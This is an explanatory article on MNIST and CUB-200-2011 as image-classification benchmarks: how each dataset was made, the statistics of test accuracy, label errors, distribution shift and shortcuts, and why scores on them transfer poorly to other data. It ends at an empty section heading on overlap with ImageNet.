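# MNIST and CUB-200 as image benchmarks: what they measure and why success on them transfers poorly

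## Test scores, distribution shift and three meanings of transfer

MNIST and CUB-200-2011 are collections of labelled images that researchers use to test image classifiers, which assign each image to one of a fixed set of categories. MNIST holds 70,000 grey-scale images of single handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and the task is to name the digit. CUB-200-2011, usually shortened to CUB (for Caltech-UCSD Birds), holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Its labels give the species, visible attributes such as wing colour, and the positions of body parts.

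Both datasets are benchmarks, meaning that many groups test their methods on the same images so that their scores can be compared. Much of this work is meant to show that a method for explaining classifiers, or for making them harder to fool, works in general. Reading digits or naming birds is seldom the real aim, but testing a method on a small dataset takes little compute. How much the results show depends on what the score measures and what researchers want to infer from it.

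### What a test score estimates

An image classifier is a function that takes an array of pixel values and returns a label. The array has 784 numbers for an MNIST image and about 150,000 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable constants called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs agree with the labels on a set of example images, called the training set.

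A large network can memorize its training images, so labeling them correctly is weak evidence that it can label new ones. Researchers therefore evaluate it on a test set not used in training. The test set contains 10,000 images in MNIST and about half of the photographs in CUB. Accuracy is the share of test images the network labels correctly.

People want to know how the classifier will do on images that nobody has labelled yet. If a single random process, P, generates the training, test and future images, test accuracy is an unbiased estimate of p, the probability that the classifier labels a new image from P correctly. A single process means the same population of writers or photographers, the same equipment and the same rules for including images. Test accuracy does not estimate how well the classifier will do on images from any other process.

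The estimate is also reliable only if the test set did not influence the choice of classifier, a condition that is easy to break without noticing. If a group trains 100 digit classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 99%, and reports the best MNIST test score, luck alone raises the reported figure to about 99.25%, assuming the classifiers err independently.

Practitioners do not seem to think that one number is enough to judge a model. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2020) asked 27 people, most of them practitioners or researchers in machine learning, whether a single well-designed performance metric would suffice. Most answered 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5. The questionnaire was part of their survey of visualization tools, *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models*.

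### The standard error of an accuracy

Even under ideal conditions, a different draw of test images would have given a slightly different score. The size of this wobble follows from a short calculation. Let X be 1 if the classifier gets a random image right and 0 if it does not. The mean of X is p. Since X² = X, its variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). For n independent images the variances add up, so the number of correct answers has variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

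SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In practice p is unknown, so we use the measured accuracy in its place. The interval within about two standard errors of the measured accuracy contains p roughly 95% of the time, though this rule is unreliable when the classifier makes only a few errors.

An accuracy of 99% on the 10,000 MNIST test images has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. CUB scores are less precise. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a split with 5,990 training images and 5,790 evaluation images. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on that split is 0.53 points, so a half-point gain could easily be noise. Each bird species has only about 29 evaluation images, so the standard error for a single species at the same accuracy is more than 7 points.

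The formula assumes the images are independent draws. If several test sevens come from one writer who writes them oddly, a classifier may get them all wrong, making the true uncertainty larger than the formula gives.

Comparing two models requires a different calculation, because both are usually tested on the same images and tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose model A errs on 50 of the 10,000 MNIST test images and model B on 40, a difference of 0.10 points. If the two error counts came from separate test sets, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.095 points, too large to conclude that B is better. But suppose 35 of the errors are on the same images. Then A alone fails on 15 images and B alone fails on 5. The other 9,980 don't help distinguish the models, because both are right or both are wrong. If only A fails on b images and only B fails on c, the paired standard error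 is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, where n is the number of test images. Here it is 0.045 points, less than half the difference. McNemar's test, the usual name for this comparison, calculates how often a fair coin would split the 20 disagreements at least as unevenly as 15 to 5, which is about 4% of the time.

A published table that gives only two accuracies lacks b and c, so readers cannot do this calculation from it. The calculation also doesn't cover the randomness of training. Two runs of the same method start from different random parameters and end in different networks, so a claim that one method beats another needs several runs of each. Explanations vary between runs too. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on part-prototype models, which classify an image by comparing its parts with prototypes, example patches learned in training. It lists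 as an open problem that separate training runs of such a model produce different prototypes.

### What the standard error leaves out

Distribution shift is a difference between the kind of images a model learned from and the kind it then receives. Even ten million test images from P, enough to estimate p almost exactly, would not show how well the model does on images from another source, Q.

Distribution shift does the most damage when a model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but not in the wider task. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of gull and sparrow photographs, with water in the background of 90% of the gull photographs and land in the background of 90% of the sparrow photographs. A classifier that responds only to the background scores 90% on test images from that collection, but 50% on photographs where each bird is equally likely to appear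 against either background. More testing on the original collection would not have revealed the problem. In Waterbirds, a dataset of CUB birds pasted onto landscape photographs, the training images link birds to backgrounds and the test images break that link. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) notes that this penalizes models that rely on the background.

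Elhadri and colleagues reproduce a less artificial example from medical imaging. It comes from PIP-Net, a part-prototype model that sorts skin lesions into benign and malignant. Some of its prototypes for "benign" were coloured patches that appeared only in pictures of benign lesions. The model would lose that cue at a clinic whose pictures have no such patches. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, use an older name for the problem, Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner.

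A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish between methods. On MNIST, the difference between 99.7% and 99.8% is ten images, and a few wrong labels in the test set could account for it.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a classifier err. For an image x with label y, it is a change δ, no larger than some limit ε, such that the classifier gives x + δ a label other than y. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under the worst perturbation found within that limit. It can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because leaving the image unchanged is permitted, but it can be zero even when ordinary accuracy is very high.

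In methods that explain classifiers, a feature attribution gives each input pixel a number for its influence on the prediction, usually shown as a heatmap over the image. A concept is a visual property with a human name, such as "curved beak", that a model has to predict. Neither has a measure as simple as accuracy. A classifier can name the species correctly while its heatmap highlights the wrong pixels. Elhadri and colleagues find no consensus on how to judge explanations from part-prototype models.

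### Three claims under one word

People who report success on MNIST or CUB often say or imply that it transfers. "Transfers" can mean three different things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Model transfer is the claim that a trained classifier works on images from a new source without retraining. This is the claim that distribution shift threatens, and it can be tested by running an MNIST-trained network on digits from another source and counting the errors.

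Feature transfer means reusing part of a trained network for a different task. The last layer of a classifier computes the label from a few hundred or a few thousand intermediate numbers, called features. An engineer can discard that layer, keep everything below it and train a new last layer for the new task. If this works better than starting from scratch, or needs fewer labelled images, the features have transferred. CUB is usually the new task. Part-prototype models for images, for instance, commonly build on networks first trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, so CUB scores are partly due to ImageNet training. Elhadri and colleagues attribute the low image resolution of these models to this practice.

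Method transfer is the claim that if a procedure succeeds on one dataset, it will also succeed on others when someone reruns it there from scratch, with a newly trained network. Most papers that propose a method need this claim, since few readers want the digit classifier in the results table. Critics who complain that interpretability research has stayed at the scale of MNIST are doubting method transfer.

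Either a model or a method can transfer without the other. A network trained on MNIST may do badly on photographs of house numbers even though the same architecture does well when retrained on them, in which case only the method transfers. Conversely, a technique that makes a digit classifier ignore colour may produce a model that transfers to digits in any colour, yet the technique may do nothing for a bird classifier whose shortcut is the background.

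Model transfer and method transfer also differ in what counts as a sample. For model transfer the sample consists of images, and a few thousand from the new source give a tight estimate. For method transfer the sample consists of datasets, so wins on MNIST and CUB-200 are only two data points, however many images each dataset contains. If two methods were equally good and a coin toss decided the winner on each dataset, a given method would win both a quarter of the time. There may be good reasons to expect a method to carry over to other datasets, but the standard errors in the results table don't provide them.

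According to Elhadri and colleagues, researchers usually test part-prototype models by measuring accuracy on benchmarks with classes of similar size and test images from the same distribution as the training images. These tests typically include no images from outside that distribution. Rerunning published methods on new data would help, but it is difficult. *A Systematic Review of Explainable CNNs for Image Classification* (Hasić and Krivić, 2026) covered 130 papers from 2020 to 2025 and examined 81 accompanying code repositories. About 95% of the codebases were research prototypes, and two-thirds had inconsistencies with the publication they accompanied.

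The later sections mainly cover model transfer and method transfer. They discuss feature transfer only where a result on CUB depends on what a network had already learned from other data.

### How common the two datasets are

Poor transfer matters more if much of the literature relies on these images. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues reviewed 200 papers on visualization for trust in machine learning and found MNIST in 17 of them, more than any other dataset. Iris, a table of flower measurements from 1936, was next with 12, followed by a table of wine qualities with 10. The follow-up, *Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited* (Chatzimparmpas, Kucher and Kerren, 2024), extended the collection to 542 articles up to September 2023. MNIST was again first, with 57 articles, ahead of the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (31 together) and ImageNet (29).

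The larger collection of 542 articles includes the original 200, so it is more informative to compare those 200 with the 342 added later than to compare the two totals. Of the added articles, 40 used MNIST, or 12%, against 8.5% of the original 200. MNIST's share therefore rose, even though much larger image collections had been available for years. Only about a third of the 542 articles deal with computer vision, and among those MNIST must be a good deal more common than the overall figure of 10.5% suggests.

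Research on software testing relies more heavily on MNIST. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs* (Sherin, Khan and Iqbal, 2019) covers 37 papers published up to January 2019, 35 of which reported an empirical study. Of those 35, eleven used MNIST, four used CIFAR, four used a set of driving recordings from the company Udacity, and two used ImageNet. The sample is small and now old. Only ten papers reported trying their technique on more than one classifier or other program, and Sherin and colleagues questioned whether the techniques would generalize.

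CUB's standing is harder to quantify. It is not among the 35 datasets that Chatzimparmpas, Kucher and Kerren found in at least four of their 542 articles, so it is marginal in that field. Papers on two other kinds of explanation describe it as more prominent. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, call it the standard visual benchmark for models that predict through concepts, and *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as a frequent benchmark for part-based prototype methods. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* ranks it as the most widely used dataset for telling apart closely related categories. None of these papers gives a count, but their descriptions agree and are plausible, because CUB records where each bird's beak and other parts are, and researchers need that information to check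 whether a model has found them.

The MNIST counts end in 2023, but both datasets have remained in use since. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026), a paper on how to score heatmaps, uses both, alongside CIFAR-10. It places the MNIST digits at random sizes and positions on a background of random pixels, with boxes and other shapes as distractors, to make the images more visually complex than the originals.

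## How MNIST was made and what a score on it measures

The MNIST images come from a narrow source, so a score on them applies to a narrow range of images. American adults and teenagers wrote the digits on paper forms around 1990, and a program then scaled and centred each digit. Yann LeCun and two colleagues had the dataset ready by the summer of 1994. In *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges recommend it to people who want to try methods on real-world data without much preprocessing. The three researchers had already done that work, and their choices determine which difficulties remain for a classifier.

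### Two groups of writers

The raw images came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had collected handwriting to evaluate machines for reading census forms. About 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote the digits that NIST intended for training, and 500 high-school students wrote the ones it intended for testing. The students' digits were much harder to read, possibly because the employees took more care. The program that cut the employees' forms into single characters was also older and failed more often, so many awkward digits may have been left out of the collection.

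Classifiers that made fewer than 1% errors on the employees' digits made about 10% on the students'. This is distribution shift, and MNIST's creators removed it on purpose. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) argue that an experiment's result should not depend on which part of the data is used for training and which for testing. That is a sound reason if the aim is to compare learning algorithms, but it means MNIST can't be used to test how well a classifier handles a new population of writers, as the original NIST split could.

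To mix the collections, MNIST's creators sorted the students' digits by writer, then put the digits of 250 students in the training set and those of the other 250 in the test set, nearly 30,000 digits per set. They added employees' digits to bring each set to 60,000, but then kept only 10,000 of the test images. Yadav and Bottou (2019), who traced the images back to their writers in *Cold Case*, suspect that larger sets were annoyingly slow to handle on the computers of the time.

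The 250 students wrote 5,001 of the 10,000 test digits, and 48 employees wrote the other 4,999. No writer appears in both the training and the test set, so a classifier can't score well by memorizing a writer's handwriting. But the test images aren't independent, since each student contributed about 20. If each writer supplies m images, and ρ is the correlation between errors on two images by the same writer, the variance of the error rate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 20 and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, which makes the standard error 40% larger than the formula for independent images gives. The small number of employees matters less, because their digits are clean and cause few errors.

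### From a scanned form to 28 by 28 pixels

NIST supplied each digit as a black-and-white image of 128 by 128 pixels. The MNIST program cropped the digit and scaled it to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels without changing its proportions. A digit 100 pixels tall and 60 wide becomes 20 by 12. Each new pixel here covers a block of 5 by 5 old ones, and its grey value is proportional to the share of the block that is ink. If 10 of the 25 old pixels are ink, the value is 10/25 of 255, or 102. This averaging, called anti-aliasing, produces the grey in MNIST. It mostly affects pixels at the edge of a stroke, so most values stay close to 0 or 255.

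The program then computed the digit's centre of mass, the average pixel position weighted by grey value, and placed the digit with that point at the centre of a 28 by 28 frame. LeCun reports in *MNIST handwritten digit database* that some methods, especially those that compare images directly, make fewer errors when the digits are centred by their outer edges instead.

Yadav and Bottou found a rounding error in the original MNIST program that leaves the average digit half a pixel off centre. Classifiers trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test set. Part of a high MNIST score therefore depends on the training and test images having gone through the same slightly faulty program. Digits that someone else has scanned and centred will not have gone through it.

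### What a cheque reader has to do besides

LeCun and colleagues' 1998 paper describes both their MNIST results and a machine they were building to read the amounts on bank cheques. The machine used LeNet-5, a convolutional network (one whose early layers apply the same small filters at every position in the image). Other programs had to locate the amount on the cheque and cut it into characters before LeNet-5 could identify a digit, and MNIST leaves out most of that work.

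| Difficulty | In the cheque reader | In MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the digits | A program proposes several zones that may hold the amount; the date and the cheque number look similar | Each image contains one digit and nothing else to search through |
| Separating them | A program tries many possible cuts, including cuts between touching zeros | NIST had already separated them |
| Clutter | Underlines, stray marks and bits of neighbouring characters remain in the image | The background is almost always empty |
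| Scale and position | Characters vary widely in size and height | Every digit fits the same box and sits in the middle |
| Inputs that are not digits | LeNet-5 can choose among 95 characters or answer "rubbish" | Every image shows a digit, and there are ten possible answers |

MNIST scales each character separately, which would have been risky on real cheques. LeCun and colleagues point out that an enlarged stray mark can look like a genuine 1. Cutting a number into digits in the wrong place can create ambiguous images, such as the right half of an 8, which can look like a 3. An ordinary MNIST classifier can't reject an image, so it labels even a coffee stain as one of the ten digits. MNIST also lacks colour, since NIST's original images were black and white.

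After LeNet-5 scored the candidate characters, a grammar removed strings that could not be an amount of money, and the system chose the best remaining interpretation. If its confidence was too low, it passed the cheque to a human operator. The banks considered automatic reading worthwhile if a machine read half the cheques with under 1% errors. LeNet-5 misread only 0.95% of the MNIST test digits, but if errors on the digits of an amount were independent, and each digit were as easy as in MNIST, it would get 1 − 0.9905⁶, or 5.6%, of six-digit amounts wrong. LeCun and colleagues say that in many applications the ability to reject doubtful cases matters more than the raw error rate.

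The system read 82% of 646 machine-printed business cheques correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. An earlier system had rejected 31% of the same cheques, also with 1% errors. Print is easier to read than handwriting, but the amount on a business cheque is harder to find. NCR installed the system in several American banks from June 1996. The 1998 paper gives the volume as millions of cheques per month in one place and millions per day in another.

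The cheque reader is a success for MNIST-style research, but it reused the design of a network rather than a model trained on MNIST alone. Its developers trained the network on 500,000 printed and handwritten characters from various sources, then on characters cut from real cheques, and taught it to reject fragments left by bad cuts. LeCun and colleagues credit the improvement over the earlier system partly to the larger recognizer and its training data, and partly to better use of the grammar and easier tuning of the whole system, neither of which an MNIST score would have revealed.

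### Error rates since 1998

The 1998 comparison covered most of the methods then in use. The simplest was a linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit and picks the digit with the largest sum. The nearest-neighbour method needs no training. It finds the stored training images most similar to the new one and copies their label. A support vector machine separates classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side. The later figures in the table come from other groups.

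| Method | Test error | Wrong out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (1998) | 12% | 1,200 |
| Nearest neighbours (1998) | 5.0% | 500 |
| Fully connected network, 300 hidden units (1998) | 4.7% | 470 |
| Support vector machine (1998) | 1.4% | 140 |
| LeNet-5 (1998) | 0.95% | 95 |
| Three smaller LeNets combined (1998) | 0.7% | 70 |
| System of convolutional networks (2011) | 0.27% | 27 |
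| Networks with DropConnect, a technique against overfitting (2013) | 0.21% | 21 |
| Three convolutional networks combined | 0.09% | 9 |

The last row appears to be the lowest error reported. The best and worst methods in the 1998 paper differed by 1,130 misclassified images, enough to show that convolutional networks suited the task better than linear classifiers or plain networks. The best result has since improved by only 61 images. The same method can also give different error rates. Yadav and Bottou reran nearest neighbours on the same images in 2019 and got 2.95%, well below the 5.0% reported in 1998.

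At 99.7% accuracy, the standard error on 10,000 images is √(0.997 × 0.003 / 10,000), or about 0.055 percentage points. Going from 30 errors to 25 improves accuracy by 0.05 points, which is less than one standard error. A paired comparison, which counts only the images on which the two models disagree, is more sensitive. Yadav and Bottou calculate that as few as four extra errors can be enough to call one classifier worse with 95% confidence. This holds only if the better classifier makes no errors that the other avoids, and their formula is a rough approximation for such small counts. A fair coin lands heads four times in a row 6.25% of the time, so even a four-to-zero split falls just short of the 95% standard. If the new model corrected ten of the old model's errors but made five new ones, a fair coin would produce a split at least that favorable about 15% of the time.

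It is unclear how accurately people read MNIST digits. On an older collection of postal-code digits from the US Postal Service (USPS), two people had an average error rate of 2.5%. On the NIST students' digits, the human error rate was 1.5%. If that rate applied to the 5,001 student digits in the MNIST test set, people would misread about 75 of them, more than eight times as many as the best set of networks. However, the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that people recognize essentially all MNIST digits, unlike those of the USPS. Neither human error rate was measured on the MNIST test set, so the evidence that networks read MNIST better than people do is weak.

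### Fifteen doubtful labels

Some of the remaining errors may be due to wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in the test data of ten well-known datasets. They trained a network on the MNIST training set and then adapted it to the test set by cross-validation, so that its prediction for an image never depended on that image's label. They used these predictions to estimate how often one digit was mislabeled as another, and flagged the 100 images whose labels looked least plausible.

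Five paid online workers then judged each flagged image. They saw the given label and the network's suggestion, and could choose either, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five accepted the given label, Northcutt and colleagues counted it as wrong. This happened for 15 of the 100 images, or 0.15% of the test set. For ten of the 15, most workers chose the network's suggestion; for the other five, most chose neither label or there was no majority. The true rate could be higher, because nobody checked the 9,900 images that the network had not flagged. The measured rate is still the lowest among the ten datasets; the same procedure found 0.54% in CIFAR-10 and 5.83% in ImageNet.

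A classifier that always agreed with the workers would therefore be marked wrong on at least 15 test images and score no more than 99.85%. The networks with nine errors score higher, so they must have returned the official label on at least six of the 15 images where the workers rejected it. The label may correctly record what the writer meant, and the 60,000 training images may include enough oddly written digits for a network to recognize one that puzzles people. Or someone may have tried many combinations of networks and reported one that scored best by chance. In either case, it is hard to call the drop from 15 errors to nine an improvement in reading digits.

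### The 50,000 lost test digits

Researchers have used the same 10,000 test images for decades, with so many attempts that some methods were bound to fit the peculiarities of those images. The obvious check is to test old methods on new images from the same source. MNIST's creators had produced another 50,000 test digits but left them out of the published set, and both those digits and the exact program that produced them were lost.

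Yadav and Bottou reconstructed them as a dataset called QMNIST. They wrote a program based on the published description of MNIST and an unusual resizing routine that survived in old code. Its first images looked right but didn't match the originals pixel by pixel. They then found single digits they could identify with certainty, such as the lightest zero in the training set, and adjusted the program until the grey edges matched. Once the images were close enough, they measured the distance between every reconstructed digit and every original, allowing for small shifts, and used an assignment algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. They used the worst-matched pairs to find remaining errors in the program, and repeated the process several times. They tuned the program only on the training images.

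After allowing for the 147 of 60,000 training images that were off by a whole pixel, the largest difference at any pixel between a reconstructed image and its original was typically one grey level out of 255 and never more than three. A version of LeNet-5 misclassified 0.82% of the original test images and 0.81% of their reconstructions. The reconstruction therefore explains almost none of the differences in the next table, where all models were trained on the original training set. The TFKR models are public entries in an online MNIST challenge.

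| Model | Error on the standard 10,000 | Error on the recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| TFKR-a (three networks combined) | 0.24% | 0.32% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| TFKR-c | 0.46% | 0.56% |
| TFKR-d | 0.58% | 0.69% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| TFKR-b | 0.86% | 0.97% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Fully connected network, 800 hidden units | 1.61% | 2.02% |
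| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |

Every model has a higher error rate on the recovered digits. The increase is only 0.08 to 0.41 percentage points, but for VGG-11 it means 43% more errors. Yadav and Bottou attribute the increase to overuse of the test set. Some of it may be chance, because all ten models were tested on the same 10,000 images, and if those happened to be slightly easy, every model would score better on them. Nearest neighbours can hardly have overfitted, since the only number to tune is the number of neighbours, yet its error rate also rises by 0.24 points.

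Of the 45 possible pairs of models, 43 ranked in the same order on the new digits as on the standard set. The exceptions were VGG-11 against ResNet-18 and LeNet-5 against TFKR-b, each originally separated by only four images. For nearest neighbours and support vector machines, the settings that worked best on the standard set also worked best on the new digits.

Rankings stay reliable longer than error rates because two models tested on the same images are affected by the same chance selection of images. Yadav and Bottou give an example in which one classifier makes 200 errors and another 170, with 40 images missed only by the first and 10 only by the second. The conclusion that the second is better would still hold after correcting for up to 4,545 such comparisons. But after correcting for only 50 experiments, the first classifier's error rate is uncertain by half a percentage point, which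 is more than the gap between the two classifiers. Yadav and Bottou conclude that a change in the kind of data is far more dangerous than reusing a good test set. QMNIST can't test that directly, since its digits come from the same two groups of writers and went through the same processing steps as MNIST's. It does show that overfitting to the 10,000 test images is not the main problem with MNIST scores.

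### Whether researchers ask if MNIST suits their purpose

A dataset can have good labels and a stable ranking and still be wrong for a given question. In *Standardness Clouds Meaning*, Cech, Wegen and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers often don't check whether a dataset fits their question because it counts as standard. Of the 15 papers since 2015 they looked at that used MNIST, only two, including Yadav and Bottou's, analysed whether it suited their purpose. Cech and colleagues picked the papers from the top Google Scholar results and say this was not a systematic survey, so the proportion is only indicative.

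They also found MNIST's labels well defined. They recognized a zero in each of the first 100 images labelled 0, whereas in a collection of newsgroup messages, only 26 of 100 posts labelled as atheism were about atheism. When they used t-SNE, which arranges images on a plane so that similar ones lie close together, the zeros formed a coherent cluster. One stray zero landed among the sevens but was still recognizable.

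This is weak evidence that the labels as a whole are correct. If 0.15% of labels were wrong everywhere, 100 random images would contain no wrong one 86% of the time, and one would expect more errors among fours and nines, which are easier to confuse than zeros. The check by Northcutt and colleagues is much stronger and supports the same conclusion. Cech and colleagues go further and infer that higher accuracy on MNIST now means a better solution of the use case, but that follows only if the use case is naming single, centred digits by similar writers. In reading cheques, most of the difficulty lies in the steps that NIST and the creators of MNIST had completed before any classifier was given an image.

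## How CUB-200 was made and what a score on it measures

A classifier has to handle more variation in CUB than in MNIST. The photographs are in colour, the bird may be anywhere in the frame, and it may be flying, swimming or partly hidden behind a branch. The task is also harder for people. Almost any adult can name a digit, but few can tell 200 bird species apart, and most of the paid workers who helped to label the photographs probably could not. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, concentrated on birds to keep the research manageable, and expected many of the lessons about methods to carry over to other animals, plants and objects.

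### Telling similar species apart

Fine-grained classification means sorting images into categories within one kind of thing, such as species of bird or models of car. A classifier can use legs and wheels to tell a person from a car, but all birds have the same basic parts, so it has to tell species apart by their colours, patterns and proportions. Photographs of a single species can also look very different because the light, background and pose vary. Guessing at random among the 200 species in CUB-200 gives an accuracy of about 0.5%, compared with 10% on MNIST.

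Some pairs of species are much harder to separate than others. In *Elusive Images*, Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues (2024) measured this difficulty with 30 classifiers, training six kinds of network five times each. For each pair of species, they recorded the probabilities that the classifiers assigned to the two names on photographs of both. This gives two distributions, P for photographs of one species and Q for photographs of the other. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Averaged over both directions, it was 35.9 for the American pipit and the common tern but only 0.5 for the common tern and Forster's tern. CUB accuracy averages over easy and hard distinctions, so it can be high even if a classifier is close to guessing between the two terns.

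### Where the photographs and their labels came from

Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010) presented the first version of the dataset in *Caltech-UCSD Birds 200*. They downloaded photographs from Flickr, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, filtered them. This version has 6,033 photographs, about 30 per species, with a rough outline of each bird. For the 2011 version, Wah and colleagues almost doubled the number of photographs and added the positions of body parts. They took the species names from an online field guide, searched Flickr for each one and showed every result to several workers. Most species have 60 photographs, typically about 500 by 500 pixels.

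The workers could remove obvious mistakes, but they were poor at identifying birds. In *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists* (2015), Van Horn, Branson and colleagues tested Mechanical Turk workers on sparrows, with a gallery of pictures for each of 37 possible answers. Even the majority vote of ten workers was wrong more than 30% of the time. Experts who checked the unfiltered Flickr results for 40 species found that 81% were correct. Most of the knowledge behind CUB's species labels therefore seems to come from the people who uploaded and captioned the photographs.

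The suggested split has 5,994 training and 5,794 test photographs, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. That is about 30 training photographs per species, compared with roughly 6,000 per digit in MNIST. The photographs have four kinds of label:

| Label | What it records | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Species | One of 200 names | The Flickr search, then votes by several workers |
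| Bounding box | A rectangle around the bird | Mechanical Turk workers |
| Body parts (keypoints) | Position and visibility of 15 parts, such as the beak | Five workers per photograph |
| Attributes | 312 yes-or-no values in 28 groups | One worker per photograph |

Wah and colleagues set the position of each body part to the median of the five workers' clicks. If the horizontal positions are 201, 203, 204, 206 and 340 pixels, the median is 204, while the one stray click pulls the mean up to 231. Placing a part takes little knowledge of birds. In a similar task with 11 parts, Van Horn and colleagues found Mechanical Turk workers as accurate as bird enthusiasts. The part positions are therefore probably more reliable than the species labels.

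The attributes came from an online tool for identifying birds. They are grouped into 28 questions about visible properties, such as the colour of the belly, which has 15 possible answers. Across the dataset, these questions produced about 330,000 sets of answers and 3.7 million yes-or-no values. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a single worker annotated each image, so no second opinion could correct a careless answer. In one of their examples, the worker described a bird's body and tail although only its head is visible.

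Workers also rated their certainty from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely). About 55% of the image-attribute pairs that Saralajew and colleagues examined had the top rating. The ratings are subjective, so one worker's 3 may be another's 4. Disagreement about a beak's shape can't be measured because only one worker described it, whereas five marked its location. Many researchers who train concept models replace these individual answers with 112 attributes whose values are the same for every photograph of a species.

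### Birds and evidence that CUB leaves out

Flickr users tend to upload photographs in which the bird is easy to see, and the workers' votes narrowed the selection further. Van Horn and colleagues found that this filtering discarded an average of 11.6% of the correct photographs of each species, and that the discarded photographs tended to be the most difficult ones. If a classifier were right on 90% of the photographs that remained and 60% of those discarded, its accuracy on all the correct Flickr photographs would be 0.884 × 90% + 0.116 × 60%, or 86.5%.

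Distant birds are uncommon in CUB. Anderson and colleagues collected 16,876 photographs of the same 200 species from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers record wildlife and check each other's identifications. The bird took up little of the frame in many more of these photographs than in CUB's.

CUB also has nearly equal numbers of images of each species, so accuracy on it can overstate how often the name of a rare species would be correct in the field. Suppose a classifier confuses two similar species 10% of the time in each direction. In a test set with equal numbers of both, each name is correct 90% of the time. If one species is 50 times as common in the field, a sample of 510 birds would have 500 common ones and 10 rare ones. On average, the classifier would give the rare name to 50 of the common birds and 9 of the rare ones. The rare name would then be correct only 9 times out of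 59, or 15% of the time, although overall accuracy would still be 90%.

A birdwatcher can use the place and the season to correct for this. If a picture fits two terns equally well, but one is 20 times as common on that coast in that month, the odds are 20 to 1 in favor of the more common tern, a probability of about 95%. The file list in shiyegao's GitHub copy, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, includes no location or date for the photographs, so a classifier trained on CUB can't learn to make this correction.

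Each photograph has one species label, even though males, females and young birds of the same species can look quite different. The bird experts who organized a later dataset, NABirds, divided two species of hawk into six visual categories. If most CUB photographs of a species show males, a classifier can misidentify all the females with little effect on its score.

A standard CUB classifier assigns one of the 200 species to every image, even a photo of a penguin, which is not on the list. Van Horn and colleagues, who built a public bird-identification service, call the choice of categories in CUB and ImageNet somewhat arbitrary and of limited use for real applications.

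### What 494 wrong labels do to a score

Experts from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology checked all 11,788 photographs in CUB for Van Horn and colleagues and found 494 with the wrong species label. That is 4.2%, although the published rate is about 4.4%. Of the mislabeled photographs, 252 show a species that isn't among CUB's 200, and 242 show a different species that is. CUB's error rate is almost 30 times the 0.15% found in the MNIST test set, though workers judged only 100 suspicious MNIST digits rather than every image.

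If the errors are spread evenly, about 243 of the 5,794 test photographs have wrong labels, and a classifier that identified every bird correctly would score at most 95.8%. For about half of those 243, the correct name is not among the 200 options. A classifier that scores 90% has 579 answers marked wrong, and wrong labels could account for up to 243 of them. If they accounted for all 243, the classifier would be right on 93.9% of the correctly labelled photographs.

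The actual figure is probably lower, because people and classifiers tend to confuse the same lookalikes. If Flickr users often mislabel one sparrow species as another, the error appears in both the training and test photographs. A network that learns the error in training is then marked correct when it repeats it on the test.

Wrong labels in the training set do surprisingly little harm. Van Horn and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each of several selections of the Flickr results for 40 species and tested them all on the same expert-checked photographs.

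| Training photographs | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All search results, without filtering | 6,475 | 78% |
| At least three workers' votes | 5,002 | 77% |
| Five workers' votes | 1,277 | 68% |
| Approved by experts | 5,257 | 78% |

Requiring five votes removed many errors but left too few photographs. In a separate test, halving the training set lowered accuracy from 77% to 73%, and keeping only an eighth lowered it to 61%. When the experts removed the errors from CUB's training set, accuracy stayed about the same. Correcting the test labels is therefore more important for a trustworthy CUB score than correcting the training labels.

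### Overlap with ImageNet and larger collections

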